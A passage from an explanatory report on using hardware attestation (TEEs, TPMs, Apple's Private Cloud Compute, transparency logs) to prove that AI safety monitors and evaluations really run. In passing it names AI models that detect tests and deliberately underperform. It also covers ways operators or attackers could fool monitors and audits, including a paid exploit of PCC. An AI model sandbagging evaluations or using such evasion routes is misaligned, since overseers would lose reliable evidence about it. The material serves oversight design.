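By these figures the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, which matches their cost for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version with a confidential GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. A monitor's classifier is usually much smaller than Llama 3.1, and the company needs to audit each version only once, so even the prototype's cost might be acceptable.

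The protocol also lets a company serve the full model after an audit of the compressed one. A TEE compresses the full model and attests that the compressed version came from it, and Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit a valid approximation for the full model. Their results are a reason for caution, because the two versions differed by 7.5 points in accuracy, although they produced toxic answers at a similar rate. The accuracy gap was partly due to the tests giving the two versions different amounts of context. The attestation proves how the compressed model was made, but not that the two versions behave alike, so a company should audit the version it intends to run.

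### Attesting training, tests and conversations on a GPU

*Laminator* runs on an ordinary processor and keeps all its data inside the TEE, which is impractical for large language models. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the method to an Intel confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Their main difficulty was the training data, which can be too large for the protected memory. If the data stays on a disk that the operator controls, the operator can let the TEE hash the approved records and then swap them before training. The TEE therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

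MSH = *h*(*d*₁ || 1) × *h*(*d*₂ || 2) × … × *h*(*d*_n || *n*) (mod *q*),

where *d*ᵢ is record number *i* and *q* is a large prime. The product is the same in any order. Including the record's number exposes an operator who supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

The added time depends on how much other work there is:

| Task | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
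| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on general knowledge | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Calculating statistics of a large dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 73.9% |
| One answer from Llama 3.1 | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |

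Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the longer time, which gives lower percentages than the table, but two of their results still slightly exceed 11%. A single answer takes 43 seconds because the system spends 27 of them hashing the whole model. In a session, it hashes the model once for all 50 prompts. A monitor that checks actions all day could likewise hash its classifier once at start-up.

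The statements can form a chain because each includes the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The example company could attest that it trained classifier *W* on dataset *D*, that *W* had a certain recall on test set *T*, and that *W* gave the password upload a score of 0.90. A customer could check that H(*W*) is the same in all three statements to confirm that the classifier in use is the one with the published recall. For a conversation, the statement also covers the earlier prompts and answers, so an auditor can check what the model had read when it gave a particular reply.

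Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with an automated prover, which found no way to forge or replay a statement under their assumptions. Those assumptions exclude physical attacks, so an operator who extracted an attestation key could sign any recall figure.

### What a test result covers

Attestation proves that a particular program produced a score from particular data, but it does not make the score more precise. In Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, 12 of 500 answers (2.4%) were toxic. With so few answers, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

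A perfect score also leaves room for failures. Suppose that the example monitor blocks all of *n* = 500 test attacks, drawn at random from some larger collection. With 95% confidence, its miss rate for that collection is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 0.6%.

An agent that made 10,000 attempts of the same kind could still succeed up to 60 times. The calculation also doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and an attacker, unlike the test, does not choose attacks at random. If all the test attacks were in English, the result is weak evidence about a command with comments in Welsh.

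Testing the agent is harder still, because a capable model may behave differently if it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Their protocol stops the developer from reading the questions beforehand, but the model receives them during the test and may detect that they don't resemble ordinary work.

Stronger guarantees are possible for the monitor's explicit rules. A program that uses formal logic, like the one in NVIDIA's OpenShell, can examine every request that a rule file permits instead of a sample. If a TEE ran such a program on version 42 and signed the result together with the file's hash, a customer could confirm that the rules permit no upload to any unlisted host. This would hold for every request the rules cover, as long as the monitor applied them correctly. The program would still have to check the right property,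 since rules with this one could permit an upload of the password file to a listed host.

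## Evidence that customers, auditors and governments can check

If the example company sold its coding agent as a service, a customer would want to know that the monitor uses version 42 of its rules to check every change the agent makes to the customer's code. But the company owns the servers, runs the verifier and chooses the reference values, so it could approve a threshold of 0.99 to save money on reviewing alerts and still pass verification.

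This kind of cheating requires no stolen keys or physical attack. The company could also keep one properly monitored server for auditors and serve customers from the others. Customers therefore need evidence the company could not have produced alone.

### From a hash to something an outsider can judge

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit or a published program. In its example, a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software, and the provider could report the correct hash without customers knowing.

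A reproducible build ties the hash to source code that outsiders can read. The company publishes the monitor's source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and the build instructions. An outsider runs the build and computes

*h*′ = H(Build(*source*, *tools*)).

If *h*′ equals the hash in the attestation report, the server loaded a program built from that source code. Ordinary builds often fail this test because the compiler writes the time or a folder name into the program, so the developers have to remove such details or make them the same in every build. The comparison also has to leave out the company's signature, which an outsider cannot recreate without the private key. If all the outsiders download the same tampered compiler, they will build the same backdoor into the program and their hashes will match.

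Someone still has to read the code, and few customers have the resources to do so. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that all customers rely on one audit by a vetted firm, or that vendors publish the programs they deploy so anyone can inspect them.

Publishing the rules is riskier than publishing the monitor program, because an attacker could read version 42 to find out which hosts and commands it permits. The company could instead show the rules and the classifier weights only to an auditor. The auditor would test them and sign their hash *r*, and the customer's verifier would accept *r* only if both signatures were valid:

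Verify(*pk*_company, *r*, σ_company) and Verify(*pk*_auditor, *r*, σ_auditor).

The company could then no longer approve a threshold of 0.99 on its own. However, the auditor would have to be available whenever the rules change, which is several times a day. To reduce the delay, the auditor could let the company tighten rules by itself, as long as a program the auditor trusts confirms that the new version permits nothing the old one blocked.

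The customer also needs a verifier that the company does not control, and this verifier must receive the signed evidence, not just a verdict. MITRE's framework, by Spina and colleagues, gives end users too little for this. The operator of an AI application can see all the container hashes, IMA logs and runtime events, but an end user gets only proof that the hardware is genuine, the overall verdict and at most a summary of the rest. An end user who suspects the operator would have to negotiate for more.

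The company should publish the approved hashes in a public transparency log, and the customer's verifier should reject any hash that is not in it. The company could still briefly approve a weakened rule file, but it could not hide the approval afterwards.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has put much of this into practice in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed PCC to keep users' data private, not to prove that a safety monitor ran, but the same method would work for a monitor included in the server software. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through these steps:

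1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in an append-only public log.
2. A server, which Apple calls a node, attests its measurements and its public key.
3. The user's device checks the node's certificate and looks for the measurements in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed can read it.

A node running unlisted software therefore can't decrypt requests. The user's device enforces the check, so users don't have to read attestation reports.

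Apple promised to publish the software of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. A node can therefore run software that no outsider has inspected yet, though Apple cannot later deny having used it. That delay is tolerable for an operating system, but a company that changed its detection rules three times a day could build up 270 uninspected versions in that time.

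Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log, download a release and run it in a virtual machine. Apple has released source code only for certain components, under a limited-use licence, so outsiders cannot rebuild a whole release from source and must study the other components as compiled programs.

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes physical attacks in its threat model. It photographs each node's components at high resolution before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the node reaches the data centre. Apple also tries to stop attackers from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised node. Requests do not identify the sender, a relay run by another company hides the sender's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only some of the nodes.

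If an attacker controls *c* of *N* nodes and a device encrypts its request for *k* of them, chosen without regard to the attacker, the chance that the attacker can read the request is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*).

With illustrative values of *N* = 10,000, *c* = 10 and *k* = 50, this is about 5%, and the attacker cannot choose whose requests are in that 5%. Similar anonymity would help an auditor of safety monitors, because an operator that cannot tell the auditor's requests from a customer's cannot reserve its properly monitored server for the auditor.

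### The present state of PCC

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This should make the attack in TEE.fail harder, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key would also have to defeat another vendor's chip and imitate a machine in the ledger.

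*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for the project so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple keeps control of which PCC software its devices accept. In June, Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections on Google's servers and promised an updated security guide and details of research access later in the year.

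Apple also hired an accounting firm to examine how it sets up nodes. Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion to Google. The auditors did not test physical security at the three companies that house some of the nodes, and they gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. They also state that readers outside a few named groups "may not rely on" the report, so an ordinary iPhone owner can rely only on Apple's published software and log.

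Opening the system to researchers has uncovered at least one serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a post by the security firm Sentry, announced that Apple had paid $150,000 for a flaw in PCC. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reports that the firm's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, exploited a faulty check during a server's start-up to write files with the highest system privileges. He could then redirect data about the AI requests to his own machine. The log could not have revealed a flaw in software that Apple had approved.

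Users can also keep their own records. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri* explains how to export a report of the requests an iPhone has sent to PCC. If customers of a monitored AI service kept a similar count, it could reveal gaps in the operator's records.

Apple still has a great deal of control. On its own hardware, it designs the chips, writes the server software, operates the nodes and supplies the program on the user's device that checks them. It could weaken that program in an update, but it has published the program's source code, and an update sent to millions of devices would be hard to hide from researchers.

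### Who stands between the chip and the outsider

An outsider who checks a hardware signature also has to trust whoever certifies it. Spina and colleagues divide these arrangements into three types of trust anchor and require each report to disclose which type it uses:

| Trust anchor | How the evidence reaches the outsider | Whom the outsider has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-rooted | A certificate chain leads directly to the chip maker's public root key | The chip maker, as issuer of the certificates |
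| Provider-mediated | The cloud provider does part of the checking and usually signs the result | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| Vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the chip maker issues the certificate chain or a signed result | The chip maker, as issuer of the certificates and as operator of the service |

One server can combine silicon-rooted evidence with evidence that depends on a vendor's service. For example, a customer can trace an AMD processor's report directly to AMD's root key but rely on an NVIDIA service to verify the GPU. A customer who accepts only silicon-rooted evidence would have to reject the GPU's part or find a way to verify the GPU's certificates without the service.

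The framework describes the three types of evidence without ranking them. According to the framework, cloud providers and many of their business customers are likely to accept all three, while end users who did not choose the provider are likely to accept only silicon-rooted evidence. Provider-mediated evidence is the weakest type for a customer who suspects the cloud provider, because the provider does part of the checking.

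Evidence rooted in a chip has the same weakness if the operator also makes the chip. The Trusted Computing Group notes that chip vendors and cloud operators are less likely to collude when they are separate companies, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Evidence from Apple's own PCC nodes depends on Apple's root of trust, whereas a customer of PCC on Google's servers can use roots of trust from independent vendors.

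### Proposals for rules on AI development

Governments could use the same kind of evidence to check how companies, or other countries, develop AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, examine four uses of security features in AI chips:

- **Training and inference.** Chips could help prove how much computing a developer used, on what data, and how a model scored in a test, without revealing its weights.
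- **Cluster configuration.** Encrypted links between chips could show which ones worked together, or limit how many can.
- **Location.** A chip could report where it is, which would help enforce export controls.
- **Licensing.** A chip could refuse to operate without a current licence.

These proposals mostly concern whole data centres rather than individual monitors. A government would have to check the work a developer declares and look for hidden work. For example, a developer could attest a well-monitored model in one building and train an unmonitored one in another.

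*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. One uses the chips' own security features. Another uses network taps, attached from outside, to copy the traffic between chips, and a third uses external sensors to measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it comes from a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

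Several weak layers can add up to a strong check. If each one independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, six together would have a chance of

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

Baker and colleagues expect that a developer could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. With only the three staff and intelligence layers, the chance of detection falls to 66%. It would be even lower if those layers were not independent, for example if a government had frightened all the staff into silence.

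### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to AI chips. The processor monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and the enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. In principle, the processor could block a model from running unless an approved monitor had signed the request, much like the loader that Anthropic has suggested.

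How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the chip's owner is promising. Visible traces of tampering are enough to verify what a chip has already done, provided inspectors can find them. A promise about future use requires more, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently if it is broken.

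These functions could be added in four ways: software, firmware, parts retrofitted to existing machines, or parts built into the chip. Software on the processors that manage the AI chips would be the quickest to add, followed by new firmware, but both depend on the security of existing hardware. Firmware changes would usually also need the chip maker's signature. Retrofitted parts, such as a replacement network card, could give stronger guarantees but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect than parts built into the chip.

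Building the functions into new chips would offer the best security but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began in October 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

### What current hardware can prove

Some of these ideas need only software and chips that companies can already buy, while others depend on hardware or analysis methods that still need development:

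| Claim | Available now | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A server loaded a particular monitor and rule file | TPMs and TEEs | Protection against an owner who attacks the hardware |
| A particular model achieved a test score | TEEs, including GPUs with a confidential mode | The same protection, and methods that work across large clusters |
| A chip runs only with a valid licence | Firmware that the manufacturer could adapt | The adapted firmware, and resistance to voltage faults during start-up |
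| A cluster ran only the declared work | Partial evidence from the chips' own reports | Network taps or sensors, and reliable ways to analyse their data |
| The owner cannot remove the controls and keep using the chip | Nothing suitable on ordinary AI servers | Enclosures that disable the chip when someone opens them |

A company can therefore start now if its customers trust the physical security of its servers. Rival states could not rely on such trust in a treaty, because each would own the data centres that the other wants to check.

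### What the law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, those systems must also log events automatically. The Act does not require a TPM quote or any other hardware attestation, so a developer can meet these duties with documents, tests and ordinary logs.

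Rules based on the amount of training can also fail to cover changes to a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Someone who makes such a small change doesn't take on the developer's duties under the Act, but comparing weight hashes would still reveal the change.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask for attestation reports to establish which monitor ran on a given day. Without them, the auditor would have to rely on samples, interviews and the company's own records.

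### Hardware that works against its owner

If outsiders can trust a machine without trusting its owner, the owner does not fully control it. The free software activist Richard Stallman calls such technology "treacherous computing". He and other critics feared that media companies would use attestation to send content only to approved players, and that software companies would lock documents to their own programs. The cryptographer Ross Anderson warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, including the power to censor documents on other people's computers.

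The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, proposed a remedy called owner override. It would let an owner who was physically present make the computer attest to any software the owner chose. A website that required one browser would then receive a report naming that browser, even if the owner used another. Attestation would still reveal changes made by malware.

Supporters of trusted computing reply that nobody but the owner could then rely on the reports, and members of the Trusted Computing Group refused to add owner override. The reply is convincing for the example server, because the company could use the override to run a threshold of 0.99 while its TPM signed the hash of the approved rule file. The TPM would still help defend the company against intruders, but it would give the customer no evidence about the company.

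The EFF's argument is stronger for a personal computer, whose owner has promised nothing to the websites that request a report. The owner can decline to send one, but has little real choice if every bank and video service demands one. An AI company that sells a monitored service has promised its customers monitoring, so they have a fair claim to evidence that the monitoring takes place.

Proposals for AI hardware usually limit their scope for similar reasons. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for these chips need not apply to phones or home computers. They also warn that governments could use the mechanisms for surveillance.

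Concentration of power is harder to avoid. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes hardware rules practical but gives those companies, and the governments that can pressure them, considerable influence. If one of them controlled the licences, it could shut down a rival's data centre or a foreign government's. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and Petrie and Aarne would allow each change to the rules only if enough of the agreed parties approved it. Gomes adds that countries without their own computing infrastructure already depend on foreign providers, and favours an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

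Hardware that only reports carries less of this risk than hardware that can also shut a chip down, and its errors do less harm. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had an enclosure that disabled the chip permanently when it detected an attack, and each enclosure had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fault setting off a false alarm, the cluster would lose about ten working chips a year. If the enclosures only reported attacks, each false alarm would lead to an inspection instead.

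Outsiders also need to know that the security hardware has no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne want to publish the design so that anyone can audit it. But a published design helps only if the factory followed it, and chips have no equivalent of a reproducible build. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem. Even a successful comparison would verify only the chips scanned.
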